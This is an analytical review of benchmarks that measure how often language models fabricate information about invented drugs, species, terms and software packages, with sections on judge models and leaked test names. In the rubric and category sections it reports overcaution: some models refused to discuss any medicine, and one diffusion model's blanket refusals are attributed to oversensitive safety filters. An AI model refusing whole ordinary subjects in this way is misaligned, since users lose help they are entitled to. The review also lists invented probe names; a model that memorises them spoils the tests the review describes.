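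In PhantomBench, the result depends on how strong the hedge is. Jung and Gonen describe any information about a nonexistent concept as a hallucination, but their instructions to the judge model are more lenient. An answer fails if it gives information about the concept as if it existed, "without sufficient caveats or uncertainty." The instructions don't define "sufficient," so the judge must decide whether "I'm not sure" is enough.

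Jung and Gonen also used a finer scheme with six labels. Five count as abstention: expressions of uncertainty, suggested corrections, requests for context, guesses from the parts of a name, and answers that avoid the question but presume that the concept exists. Whether a guess from the name counts as abstention can depend on a single verb. "Levamisole dermatitis could mean skin inflammation caused by levamisole" would be an abstention, but with "is" instead of "could mean" it would be a fabrication.

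The label for presumed existence is hard to reconcile with the main instructions. "Torimadine has no single approved use" describes the drug as if it existed, without any caveat, so it should fail under the main instructions, but the finer scheme counts it as an abstention. Testers may therefore get different rates depending on which of the two prompts they borrow.

In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues told their judge to decide whether an answer shows that the AI "believes" the thing exists, and gave it worked examples. In one, the reply reports finding nothing on an invented hermit crab, *Pseudopagurodes crinita*, then describes the genus, and passes. In another, the reply offers "some general information" about an invented medicine, Trixide-H Tablet, and fails even though the example contains no details about the medicine.

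In these examples, similarly worded answers can get opposite labels. An answer that says an invented insect "appears to be a species of caddisfly" fails, but one that says Dalevo-M Granules "seems to be a specific medication" passes because it adds that the name isn't widely recognized.

Under this rubric, an answer gets no credit for expressing doubt about the details. A Claude 3 model described an invented plant, *Koponeniella brandegeei*, as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then added that this was about all it could confidently provide. Bang and colleagues still treat the answer as accepting that the plant exists, though they note that Claude models often showed this kind of caution.

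In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues at Helmholtz, who invented 200 bacteria, avoided grading free text by having each model rate its own knowledge of a bacterium as limited, intermediate or extensive. Two of their three prompts also allowed "NA" for no information. According to *Score Calculation*, a page from the same project, a model earns three points for NA or a refusal, two for limited, one for intermediate and none for extensive. Its score is the average of these points.

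### Eight answers under four rubrics

The table applies the four rubrics to the plain fabrication about torimadine and the seven mixed answers. The PhantomBench column uses the finer scheme. The Helmholtz column shows the points an answer would earn if the model's rating of its own knowledge matched what it wrote, which might not happen with a real model.

| Answer | SyntHal | PhantomBench | HalluLens | Helmholtz points |
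|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fabrication | Fabrication | Fabrication | Fabrication | 1 |
| Hedged guess | Fabrication | Abstention | Fabrication | 2 |
| Guess from the name | Fabrication | Abstention | Abstention | 3 |
| Suggested correction | Abstention | Abstention | Abstention | 3 |
| Request for context | Abstention | Abstention | Abstention | 3 |
| Refusal that presumes existence | Abstention | Abstention | Fabrication | 2 |
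| Labeled hypothetical | Fabrication | Abstention | Abstention | 3 |
| Denial with a false fact | Abstention | Abstention | Abstention | 3 |
| Result | 4 of 8 (50%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | Average 2.5 |

The same eight answers give fabrication rates from 12.5% to 50%, depending on the rubric. The PhantomBench rate would be 25% if the judge found the hedge in "I'm not sure, but torimadine might be for migraine" insufficient. SyntHal and HalluLens differ on three answers. SyntHal's rubric passes the refusal that presumes the entity exists and fails the guess from the name and the labeled hypothetical, while the HalluLens rubric does the opposite. None of the four rubrics penalizes the false statement about amantadine.

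A real test would have a smaller share of mixed answers than this sample. If all the rubrics agree on the plain answers, the fabrication rates from any two rubrics can differ by at most the share of mixed answers. A 5% share could raise the rate to 7% for a model that plainly fabricates 2% of the time, but it hardly matters for one that does so 60% of the time.

Blanket refusals pass the test without showing that the model recognized the name as invented. In *Lost in Diffusion*, Guo and Tan (2026) ran the HalluLens task with recombined names on several models, including diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several steps instead of writing it word by word. The diffusion model Dream-7B-Instruct accepted 48% of the invented names, compared with 80% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model with a similar origin. But Dream often replied only that it couldn't provide information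 on medications, and Guo and Tan attribute its apparent success to oversensitive safety filters.

Bang and colleagues checked some of the two Gemma 2 models' answers about HalluLens's invented medicines by hand, then entered a rate of 0% for both models rather than taking the rates from the judge. It would have been clearer to report that the test couldn't measure fabrication about medicines in those models.

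### What graded points add and hide

Münch and colleagues tested 57 models. When they counted only claims of intermediate or extensive knowledge as hallucinations, the rates ranged from nearly 0% to about 65%. When they also counted claims of "limited" knowledge, the lowest rate was about 0.5% and the highest about 92%, though the 65% and 92% figures may come from different models. For the weakest models, how the "limited" label is scored can therefore matter more than most differences between models.

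There is a good argument for counting "limited" answers as fabrications, because the researchers defined "limited" as knowing only basic facts or context, and there are no facts to know about a bacterium that doesn't exist. But one of the three prompts didn't offer NA, so "limited" was the lowest rating available, and choosing it may have been an attempt to abstain. Self-rating prompts should always include an option for having no information.

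Points preserve a distinction that a yes-or-no label loses, but the average can hide it again. If $n_{\text{NA}}$, $n_{\text{lim}}$ and $n_{\text{int}}$ are the numbers of NA, limited and intermediate answers among $n$ prompts, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{3n_{\text{NA}} + 2n_{\text{lim}} + n_{\text{int}}}{n}$$

A model that answers "limited" every time scores 2, and so does a model that answers NA for two-thirds of the names and claims extensive knowledge of the other third. A microbiologist would find the second model much more dangerous on that third of the names. The scoring also treats moving from NA to limited as equally bad as moving from intermediate to extensive, which nothing in the test supports. Publishing the share of each label avoids both problems.

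Self-ratings also don't show how the model would answer an ordinary question about the bacterium. It could choose NA and still describe the bacterium, much as some models in PhantomBench explained terms they had rejected. Self-ratings require few resources and no judge model, but a tester should compare them with written answers for at least some of the names.

### False claims inside abstentions

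An abstention can still contain an error about something real, as with the wrong date for *New Grub Street*. When Jung and Gonen asked Qwen 3 8B about the "Delta Air train crash," it replied that no such event appeared to be well documented. It then described a Delta plane briefly grounded in 2017 because of a train derailment near the Atlanta airport. Jung and Gonen mark that incident as a hallucination.

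To see how common this is, they read 64 abstentions from different models and prompts. Of these, 23 (35.9%) made specific factual claims about related things, which they checked against web sources. Eleven answers, or 17.2% of all 64, contained something false or nonexistent. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 28%.

Abstentions that contain false claims can outnumber the fabrications that the test records. Suppose a model fabricates details about 10 of 100 invented names and abstains on the other 90. If 17.2% of those abstentions contain a false claim, about 15 more answers include false information. The share probably varies between models, since a model that replies only "I don't know" adds no such claim.

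These errors don't belong in the fabrication rate, but they matter to anyone deciding whether to use the model. Finding them takes fact-checking, so most testers can check only a sample. Checking 50 to 100 abstentions per model should be enough to show whether the errors are rare or common.

### Checking the judge model against people

Human readers can't label tens of thousands of answers, so a judge model labels them and testers compare a sample of its labels with human ones. In the table, κ is Cohen's kappa.

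| Study | Judge model | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 440 answers about invented things, from 11 models | 94.77% agreement |
| Lu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 answers about invented things | 100% agreement |
| Lu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 120 answers about real things | 83.3% agreement (κ = 0.75) |
| Jung and Gonen | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 120 answers | Passed a comparison with each of four people |
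| Guo and Tan | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 answers about invented things | 91.0% agreement (κ = 0.81) |

The perfect agreement is less impressive than it looks. Lu and colleagues drew the 200 answers at random, and their main prompt asked for a single short phrase, which often produces either a bare value, such as "Scorpius," or a statement that the model has no information. Their rubric also leaves the judge little to decide, since any specific value counts as fabrication. Agreement was lower, at 83.3%, on the sample about real things, which deliberately included facts that are ambiguous or change over time. That task also used three labels and a reference answer, so harder answers may not explain the whole difference.

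A simple calculation shows how easy answers flatter a judge. Suppose a judge model agrees with people on 99% of plain answers but only 60% of mixed ones. If 5% of the sample is mixed, the overall agreement is

$$0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.97$$

If 30% of the answers in the sample are mixed, the same judge's agreement falls to 87%. A tester who reports 97% agreement and then uses the judge on a verbose model that hedges often will be too confident in the labels.

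Jung and Gonen used the Alternative Annotator Test, which sets aside each of the four human annotators in turn and measures whether the judge model or that person better matches the other three. The judge compared favorably with all four. This comparison is sensible because people also disagree about mixed answers, and it would be unfair to expect a judge to agree with people more often than they agree with one another.

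The test is fairly lenient, however. It allows the judge to do somewhat worse than a person, by a margin Jung and Gonen set at 0.15, because a model is so much cheaper. It also counts ties in the judge's favor. Easy answers that everyone labels the same way produce ties, so a sample of mostly easy answers would make almost any competent judge look good. One of the four annotators was also an author of the study.

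Guo and Tan balanced their 100 answers across models and outcomes, and used the majority label from three annotators. Balancing the outcomes prevents a judge from scoring well by always choosing the more common label, but it doesn't ensure that the sample includes many hard answers.

One way to find mixed answers and check how a judge handles them is to run two judge models on all the answers and have people read every answer on which the two disagree, or a large sample of those, along with a smaller sample of the rest. The tester should report the judge's agreement with the human readers separately for plain and mixed answers, and ideally check it for each tested model too, especially if the judge is one of them. Llama 3.1 70B was both a judge and a tested model in HalluLens, as was Gemini 2.5 Flash in PhantomBench.

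### What changes when the judge changes

Lu and colleagues also tried a much cruder judge, a program that labeled every answer a hallucination unless it contained a phrase from a list of refusals, such as "could not find" or "cannot answer." On 24,000 answers, the program agreed with Gemini 96.4% of the time. For such a simple method to agree this often, most of the answers must have been easy to judge, which is another reason not to read too much into Gemini's perfect agreement with people.

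Using the phrase list instead of Gemini would have made little difference to the overall hallucination rate. The list agreed with Gemini on 98.3% of the answers Gemini labeled hallucinations and 94.3% of those it labeled refusals. The overall hallucination rates, calculated from the published figures, were about 52% with Gemini and 54% with the phrase list.

As with collisions, the effect is much larger for a model that rarely fabricates. Let $h$ be the true fabrication rate, $s$ the share of fabrications that a judge labels correctly, and $t$ the share of abstentions that it labels correctly. The test will report

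$$\text{observed rate} = sh + (1-t)(1-h)$$

If Gemini's labels are correct and $h$ is 1%, the phrase list would report

$$0.983 \times 0.01 + 0.057 \times 0.99 = 0.066$$

That is more than six times the true rate, and nearly all of it comes from abstentions that the program failed to recognize. A judge model can have the same problem. Bang and colleagues' judge disagreed with people on about 5% of answers, which is small beside Mistral 7B's average rate of 86%. But Llama 3.1 405B accepted only 2.3% of the invented businesses, events and brands, and judge errors of that size might account for much of that figure or hide a higher one. When rates are low, people should read every answer the judge labels a fabrication and a sample of the abstentions.

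Phrase lists also work better for some models than for others. In Guo and Tan's test, LLaDA2.0-mini, another diffusion model, declined 1,215 times, and 564 of those answers used the phrase "As of now, there is no." Adding that phrase to the list would catch nearly half of the model's refusals. Ling-mini-2.0, a non-diffusion model, declined 395 times without using any template more than 100 times, so a list would need many more entries to catch its refusals. A phrase list that works for one model could therefore make another look worse just because the second model declines in more varied language.

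Guo and Tan replaced the Llama judge in HalluLens with Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted 79.6% of recombined names, compared with 64.5% in the original study. The change of judge may not explain the 15-point increase, because they also made new names and may have used a different mix of species and medicines. In the original study, Qwen accepted 38% of the invented medicines and 90% of the invented plants, so a change in the mix could account for the whole increase. Having both judges label the same saved answers would isolate the judge's effect.

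### A recommended set of labels

Much of the disagreement between the rubrics comes from putting several questions into one label. A judge model can answer the questions separately:

1. Does the answer treat the invented thing as real?
2. Does it give a specific detail about the invented thing?
3. If so, does it express doubt about that detail?
4. Does it make a factual claim about anything else?

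The first three questions determine the label.

| Treats it as real | Gives a detail | Expresses doubt | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Confident fabrication |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Hedged fabrication |
| Yes | No | Not applicable | Presumed existence |
| No | Yes | Either | Guess about an unrecognized name |
| No | No | Not applicable | Abstention |

Empty, unfinished or off-topic answers need a sixth label, "unusable," as do refusals to discuss a whole subject. The answer to the fourth question doesn't change the label, but it shows which abstentions need fact-checking.

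The rubric should include a few difficult examples. When Guo and Tan asked Ling-mini-2.0 about the invented medicine "forage axacap," it called the medicine "Forage Axacabep," gave another name for it, and said it was not widely documented in mainstream medical literature. Guo and Tan present this as one way the model refuses. Under the labels above, it is a fabrication, because the answer treats the medicine as real and invents an alternative name for it. The rubric should specify in advance whether a remark like the one about documentation makes a fabrication hedged.

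The fabrication rate should combine confident and hedged fabrications, with the two shares shown separately. Suppose the hospital gets these results for 100 invented drugs:

| Label | Answers |
|---|---|
| Confident fabrication | 6 |
| Hedged fabrication | 9 |
| Presumed existence | 3 |
| Guess about an unrecognized name | 7 |
| Abstention | 73 |
| Unusable | 2 |

The hospital would report a fabrication rate of 15%, made up of 6% confident and 9% hedged fabrications, and publish the full table so that readers could work out the rate under other rules. The rate is 22% if every answer with a specific detail counts, as in SyntHal, and 18% if every answer that treats the drug as real counts, as in HalluLens. The hospital should choose its main rate before running the test, because choosing afterwards would let it pick any figure from 6% to 22%.

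### Whether a hedged guess is a failure

The best reason to count a hedged guess as a failure is that it expresses doubt about a detail while assuming that the entity exists. "I'm not sure, but the usual dose of torimadine is probably 5 mg" implies that there is a usual dose and that 5 mg has a fair chance of being right. Both are false because the drug is fictitious. A guess that begins "I don't recognize this drug" gives the user the most important information, so it has a separate label above.

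Hedges also get lost when answers are reused. Someone who copies the dose into a note may leave out "I'm not sure," and a program that extracts numbers from answers will drop it. If hedged guesses always passed, a developer could lower a model's fabrication rate to zero by training it to begin every answer with "I'm not sure," without making it any better at recognizing unknown names.

However, a hedged guess, unlike a confident fabrication, warns the user to check the answer. A rubric that scores the two alike gives a developer no credit for replacing confident fabrications with hedged ones, although that is an improvement. This is a good reason to report the share of each separately, but not to leave hedged guesses out of the total.

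A more serious objection is that if a model stops guessing about invented names, it may also stop guessing about obscure real entities, where a hedged guess is sometimes right and useful. Brzezinka's study of the Bielik models gives some reason to expect this, since it found that obscure athletes and invented ones looked fairly similar in the models' internal activity. A probe can't detect the loss of these useful guesses, because every guess about an invented name is wrong.

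Real-name controls can show whether an assistant's hedges help users tell invented drugs from real ones. If the assistant expresses doubt in 60% of its answers about invented drugs and 55% of its answers about real ones, the hedge is mostly a habit, and users will learn to ignore it. If the figures are 60% and 5%, the hedge is a useful warning. The hospital should still count hedged doses as failures, because a member of staff who reads "probably 5 mg" could act on a dose for a drug that doesn't exist.

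## Why rates differ between kinds of invented thing and between studies

In HalluLens, Claude 3 Haiku (2024) accepted 69% of the invented species and medicines as real, but only 10% of the invented businesses, events and products. GPT-4o accepted 66% and 19%, respectively. The same judge model scored all the answers under the same rubric, so the gap between the two groups must come mostly from the names, the kinds of thing they stand for, or both.

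### Species, medicines and businesses

Bang and colleagues also give separate rates for medicines and for three groups of species. The last row of the table averages 11 models, leaving out the two Gemma 2 models because they refused to discuss any medicine.

| Model (all 2024) | Medicines | Animals | Plants | Bacteria | Businesses, events, products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 28% | 59% | 93% | 97% | 10% |
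| Claude 3 Sonnet | 11% | 62% | 76% | 94% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 68% | 82% | 91% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21% | 19% | 71% | 81% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 9% | 11% | 14% | 12% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 93% | 99% | 97% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% (refused) | 78% | 76% | 90% | 21% |
| Average without Gemma | 34% | 50% | 70% | 76% | 25% |

Most of the difference in rates is between species and everything else. The rate for medicines, 34%, is closer to the rates for businesses, events and products than to the rate for bacteria, even though the researchers made both medicine and species names by recombining real ones. Llama-3.1-405B's rates hardly differed across the four groups of recombined names, so the effect of category doesn't hold for every model.

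The Gemma refusals distort the published averages. Gemma 2 27B averages 61% across all recombined names, better than GPT-4o's 66% (lower is better), but on species alone it averages 81.3% and GPT-4o averages 80.6%.

Model rankings on the two sets of names agree only moderately. Kendall's tau measures this by taking every pair of models and checking whether both sets put them in the same order. With 13 models there are 78 pairs, of which 62 agree and 16 don't:

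$$\tau = \frac{62 - 16}{78} = 0.59$$

Claude 3 Haiku is involved in seven of the 16 reversals. It did slightly worse than Qwen2.5-7B on recombined names (69% against 64%) but much better on businesses, events and products (10% against 34%).

### Terms, festivals and elections

PhantomBench covers more categories. Jung and Gonen built its names from 17 sources and published results for each source, model and kind of question. The table shows results for some of the categories, averaged over the four kinds of question.

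| Invented names | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festivals | 2% | 20% | 89% | 32% |
| Diseases, such as "hemophilia lymphoma" | 15% | 10% | 64% | 29% |
| Legal terms | 19% | 10% | 70% | 29% |
| Historical events | 9% | 13% | 77% | 28% |
| Shows and exhibitions | 2% | 12% | 88% | 24% |
| Medical words, such as "Clutterine" | 4% | 5% | 64% | 18% |
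| Elections | 4% | 8% | 57% | 17% |

The category matters much less here than the model. Average fabrication rates range from 17% to 32% across the 17 sources and from 7% to 73% across the six models. The categories that produce more fabrication also differ between models. Llama 3.1 8B fabricated about nine times as often on legal terms as on festivals, but Gemma 3 12B fabricated more on festivals.

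### Medical and legal models

Jung and Gonen compared three specialized models with general models from the same families to see whether extra training in medicine makes a model better at spotting invented medical terms.

| Invented terms | General model | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Gemma 3 4B: 90% | MedGemma 4B: 47% |
| Medical | Mistral 7B v0.1: 67% | BioMistral 7B: 76% |
| Legal | Mistral 7B v0.1: 64% | SaulLM 7B: 90% |

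The specialized model had a much lower rate in one pair and a higher rate in the other two. Specialized training may teach a model to write fluently about a field without teaching it which terms don't exist, but three pairs are too few to show this. Jung and Gonen also didn't include the specialized models in their comparison with real concepts, so MedGemma may just decline more medical questions of every kind. A hospital shouldn't assume that a medical model will handle invented drugs better. Even MedGemma's 47% is well above the rate for Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, on any of the medical sources.

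### Software packages, laws and people

Some of the highest rates are for software. *Refusing the Impossible* asked 17 open models to write code using packages and other components that don't exist.

| Nonexistent component | All 17 models | The five largest |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript packages (npm) | 94% | 87% |
| Rust packages (crates) | 87% | 84% |
| C header files | 76% | 68% |
| Go modules | 63% | 50% |
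| Python packages (PyPI) | 63% | 50% |
| Java APIs | 33% | 15% |

Of the 17 models, 16 wrote code for "dotenv-vault-lite", an invented JavaScript package. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model tested, with 671 billion parameters, accepted all 22 invented JavaScript and Rust packages. MiniMax-M3, from 2026, accepted half of them. An attacker can exploit this by publishing harmful code under a name that models tend to accept or invent.

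The models fabricated on only 14% of the requests that misspelled a real package's name, so an invented package with an ordinary-looking name is a far harder test than a typo.

The ranking of programming languages is based on few names. The test has 12 invented JavaScript packages and 10 invented Rust ones, all written by hand, and the JavaScript names may just be more convincing. The gap between JavaScript and Java is probably too large for that to be the whole explanation, but the smaller gaps could easily change with new names.

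In this test, differences between requests accounted for 34% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between models for 15%. The model seems to matter more than the request in PhantomBench because its category averages combine hundreds or thousands of names, so the differences between individual names mostly cancel out. The programming requests are also more varied, since they include misspellings and impossible algorithms as well as invented packages.

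For laws, the 2026 results come mainly from counting the false citations that models produce unprompted. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal questions, checked the sections that 33 models cited. Of 19,815 citations to nonexistent sections, 16,209 named a law that isn't in the statute book, and the rest cited nonexistent sections of real laws. Two small Nemotron models produced most of the invented laws, so the total is a poor guide to models in general. The 13 proprietary models invented few or no sections when they had a search tool.

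These rates can't be compared with fabrication rates from a probe, because the denominator is different. A model that cites 99 real sections and one invented section has a rate of 1%, but the same model might describe every invented law a tester asks about.

Rates for invented people vary too. SyntHal includes many invented people, but Lu and colleagues designed it to compare facts, and a person's profession may be easier to make up than a spouse's name. The models that Brzezinka tested on invented athletes also differed widely in how often they abstained.

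### Testing the explanations

Models may accept more invented species than invented medicines because biologists name species by strict rules, so a recombined name such as "Penapis lusitanica", from HalluLens, looks exactly like a real one. Recombined medicine names often look wrong. When Guo and Tan repeated the test, their medicines included "ertycin zep cranberry" and "it fibre fc". How valid the names look doesn't explain the differences among species, though. Animals, plants and bacteria all have two-part Latin names, but Qwen2.5-14B accepted 19% of the invented animals and 81% of the invented bacteria.

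Another explanation is that models have learned some sets well enough to detect an extra member. People write far more about animals than about bacteria, which could explain Qwen's results. Similarly, *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports that 15% of the laws that models cited were false, compared with 67% of the court precedents. A legal code has a limited number of articles, whereas courts keep issuing new decisions. But precedents may also be harder to cite accurately, and a wrong identifier for a real ruling may have counted as a hallucination.

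Other results fit this explanation badly. Training data should cover major historical events better than shows and exhibitions, but Gemma 2 9B fabricated more on historical events than on any other PhantomBench category. One of the invented C headers supposedly belongs to OpenSSL, a widely used library with a public list of headers, yet models fabricated on 76% of the header requests. Elections have the lowest average fabrication rate in PhantomBench, perhaps because governments keep records of them, but names such as "Polish Amarante municipal election" also contain errors that a model can detect.

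Refusals to discuss a whole subject clearly explain some low rates. They account for both Gemma 2 scores on medicines, and Guo and Tan found similar refusals in Dream-7B-Instruct. Their effect on other models is unknown because HalluLens has no matching set of real medicines. Claude 3 Sonnet's 11% could reflect caution about drugs or an ability to spot invented ones. The caution doesn't seem to extend to medicine as a whole, since invented diseases have one of the higher average rates in PhantomBench.

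The most serious problem is that the method of inventing names varies with the category. In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues recombined all the species and medicine names but had language models propose all the businesses, events and products. The gap between Claude 3 Haiku's 69% and 10% could therefore come from the category, the method, or both.

There is some evidence that the form of a name affects how often models fabricate within a category. PhantomBench has one set of medical names like "Clutterine" and another like "hemophilia lymphoma". Five of the six models fabricated at least twice as often on the second set, probably because its names contain real words that a model can explain. The average rates were 18% for the first set and 29% for the second, and this 11-point difference is most of the range across all 17 sources.

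Rates also depend on which language model invents the names. In a separate HalluLens experiment, Mistral Nemo accepted 75% of the names it had invented and a higher share of names from other models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B both found Llama's names harder to reject, so a model isn't always best at rejecting its own inventions.

A tester can separate category from method by making names for each category in both ways. Suppose a hospital tests 100 names of each type and gets these fabrication rates:

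| | Recombined names | Names from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 40% | 22% |
| Businesses | 30% | 12% |

Recombining adds 18 points in both rows, and asking about medicines instead of businesses adds 10 points in both columns. A tester with only the recombined medicines and the model-written businesses would see a 28-point gap and might attribute all of it to the difference in subject.

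### The same model in different studies

Several studies tested the same models, so the studies can be compared. The PhantomBench column for meaning questions is the closest match to HalluLens, which asks for a general description. The SyntHal column is for the prompt that required a short phrase.

| Model (all 2024) | HalluLens, species and medicines | HalluLens, businesses, events, products | PhantomBench, meaning questions | PhantomBench, all questions | SyntHal, short phrase |
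|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 7% | 14% | 7% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59% | 21% | 25% | 17% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64% | 34% | 11% | 9% | 87% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 95% | 78% | 51% | 34% | 48% |

Qwen2.5 7B's fabrication rate ranges from 9% to 87%. The rates differ between studies even for the same type of question. Qwen fabricated on 11% of PhantomBench's meaning questions but accepted 34% or 64% of the names in HalluLens. The remaining differences between the studies include the names, the judge model, and PhantomBench's rubric, which doesn't count an answer as fabrication if it has enough caveats.

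The models' ranking varies less than their rates. Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest rate in every column except the one for meaning questions, where Qwen's is slightly lower. Mistral has the highest rate in every column except SyntHal's. A reader could reasonably conclude that Llama fabricates less than Mistral, but couldn't predict how often either would fabricate in a new setting.

Rates can also differ because studies test different versions of a model. Guo and Tan found that Llama 3 8B accepted 96% of recombined names, while Llama 3.1 8B, a later version of the same size, accepted 20% in HalluLens. Guo and Tan also used new names and a different judge, but Qwen2.5 7B's rates in the two studies differed by only 15 points, so most of the Llama gap probably comes from the models. A summary that calls both versions "Llama 3" would make the results appear contradictory.

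Training a model as an assistant doesn't always make it more cautious. In Guo and Tan's test, the base version of Llama 3 8B accepted 73% of the invented names, while the assistant version accepted 96%. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate fell from 94% to 80%. SyntHal showed a large fall for Llama 3.1 8B, so the effect depends on the model and perhaps on the test.

### Reconciling the headline figures

PhantomBench gives an average rate of 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B and 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Both models answered the same questions about the same names, and the same judge scored them, so the difference is between the models. Some of it may reflect a general readiness to abstain, because Llama also abstained more on common real names. A newer model isn't necessarily better on this test, since the older Gemma 2 9B averaged only 17%.

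The paper's abstract also mentions average rates "as high as 86.7% in some cases." That figure is Gemma 3 12B's average on meaning questions alone, though some summaries present it as the average over all 21 models. The six models tested on the full benchmark averaged 33.4% on those questions.

These averages weight the 17 sources equally, although one medical source supplied 45% of the names. Weighting every name equally would change Gemma's rate from 73.3% to about 70% and Llama's from 7.3% to about 8.5%. Changes this small could still reverse the order of two models with similar rates.

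The Helmholtz test of invented bacteria is harder to reconcile with the others. Münch and colleagues report rates of 0% to 0.5% for frontier models, while GPT-4o accepted 91% of the invented bacteria in HalluLens. The three tests differ in almost every respect:

| Design choice | HalluLens, bacteria | PhantomBench | Helmholtz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 2,000, made by recombining real names | 62,411 terms, events, works and places | 200 bacteria, made in four ways |
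| The model's task | Describe the species | Answer a question about existence, meaning, date or place | Rate its own knowledge |
| Permission to decline | Not stated in the question | Not stated in the question | An "NA" option in two of three prompts |
| What counts as failure | Treating the species as real | Giving information without enough caveats | Claiming intermediate or extensive knowledge |
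| Models behind the figure | GPT-4o, from 2024 | Open models with 8 and 12 billion parameters | The best of 57 models |

The task probably matters most, because a model asked to rate its knowledge doesn't have to produce a description. Permission to answer "NA" also lowers the fabrication rate, and the models with the lowest rates may be better than GPT-4o. Published results don't show how much each factor contributes.

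The names could matter too. Münch and colleagues made four sets of 50:

- two English words, such as "Blue Apple"
- two Latin words, such as "Corpus magnum"
- a real genus with an invented second word, such as "Escherichia phantasmus"
- an invented genus with a real second word, such as "Pseudobacterium coli"

"Blue Apple" doesn't look like a microbial species name, so names like it should lower the overall rate for any model that uses a name's form to judge whether it is real. Some of the more realistic names also contain hints that they are invented. "Phantasmus" suggests a phantom, and "Pseudobacterium" means "false bacterium". HalluLens used real words for both halves of its names, so they lack such hints.

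For the frontier models, realism can't have made much difference on this task. Each set is a quarter of the test, so even if all the failures of a model with an overall failure rate of 0.5% were in one set, its rate on that set would be only 2%. Realism could have made a much larger difference for the weakest models, which failed about 65% of the time. They could have rejected every pair of English words and still reached 65% by failing on 87% of the other names.

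A tester could find out how much the task matters by running one current model on the same 200 names twice, once asking it to rate its knowledge and once asking, "What can you tell me about this species?" If the model rates its knowledge as "NA" but describes many of the species, the rating task accounts for much of the difference. If it abstains in both runs, the difference is more likely due to the names or to the improvement in models since 2024. Repeating the open question with the HalluLens bacteria would help separate those two explanations.

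## Leaked test sets and freshly generated probes

An old list of invented names is a fair test of a new model only if the model hasn't already come across the names. Once a tester publishes a list, later models may train on it, and models with search tools may find it. Bang and colleagues raise this as a problem for any test that people can download. They describe TruthfulQA, a 2022 test of common misconceptions, as saturated because training data now include it. Leakage makes models look better than they are on most tests, but on a fictitious-entity probe it can also make them look worse.

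### What a later model may learn

Suppose the hospital publishes its list under the heading "100 drugs that do not exist". A later model trained on the list might answer, "Torimadine is an invented name from a hospital's test." That answer is correct, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to a drug name that wasn't in its training data, so counting it makes the measured fabrication rate too low. The appendix to *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* lists all of the study's made-up things, such as the mineral "orrenite", in a column headed "Invented". Those names are now poor probes for any model trained on the paper.

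Published text may also describe an invented thing as real. Papers about fabrication often print examples of it, such as the HalluLens figure with an answer praising the collection of novels at Storyhouse, an invented bookstore. The figure includes an explanation that the bookstore doesn't exist, but somebody may copy the answer without it. A data file of model answers is riskier, since it may contain thousands of confident descriptions without a warning beside each one. A model that repeats these descriptions from its training data will get a high fabrication rate even though it didn't invent them.

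A bare list of names gives a model no information about them, but it might make them familiar. Features for known names can weaken a model's tendency to decline to answer, so familiarity could raise the fabrication rate. This is only a prediction, and a name that appears once in trillions of tokens may have no effect.

| What the model or its search tool finds | Likely answer | Measured fabrication rate |
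|---|---|---|
| A page that labels the name as invented | "This is a made-up name from a test." | Too low |
| A page that describes the thing as real | The details on that page | Too high |
| The name alone | Uncertain | Possibly too high |

If a model has search tools, searching for an unpublished name will usually find nothing, which can help the model abstain. Searching for a published name may lead it to the paper that lists the name. The model may abstain in either case, so the tester needs the saved search results to tell the two apart.

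### The bixonimania case

The best-known invented name to acquire false descriptions is bixonimania, a nonexistent eye condition. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented it with her team. *Nature* reported on the case in April 2026, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* summarizes that report.

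In early 2024, the team put two blog posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work that has not been peer-reviewed. The posts and papers described sore eyes and discolored eyelids, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she taught students in medicine and psychology and wanted a clear example of how text on the web ends up in a chatbot's answers.

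The team made the papers easy to recognize as fake. The name of the supposed eye condition ended in "-mania", a suffix used in psychiatry. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name translates as "lying loser", worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. At least one paper stated that it was entirely made up, and the methods described 50 made-up participants. The acknowledgments thanked the Sideshow Bob Foundation and colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

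In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted it. Some of these answers were to questions about bixonimania, and others were to questions about discolored eyelids that didn't name it. Osmanovic Thunström found that a chatbot given only the symptoms would first suggest conditions such as conjunctivitis or allergies, then bring up bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen.

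A published study then cited one of the preprints. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) examined 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes and, according to Osmanovic Thunström, mentioned bixonimania as an emerging condition of this kind. The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the article on March 30, 2026. In the notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), the editor-in-chief said the reason was three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease". The authors disagreed with the retraction.

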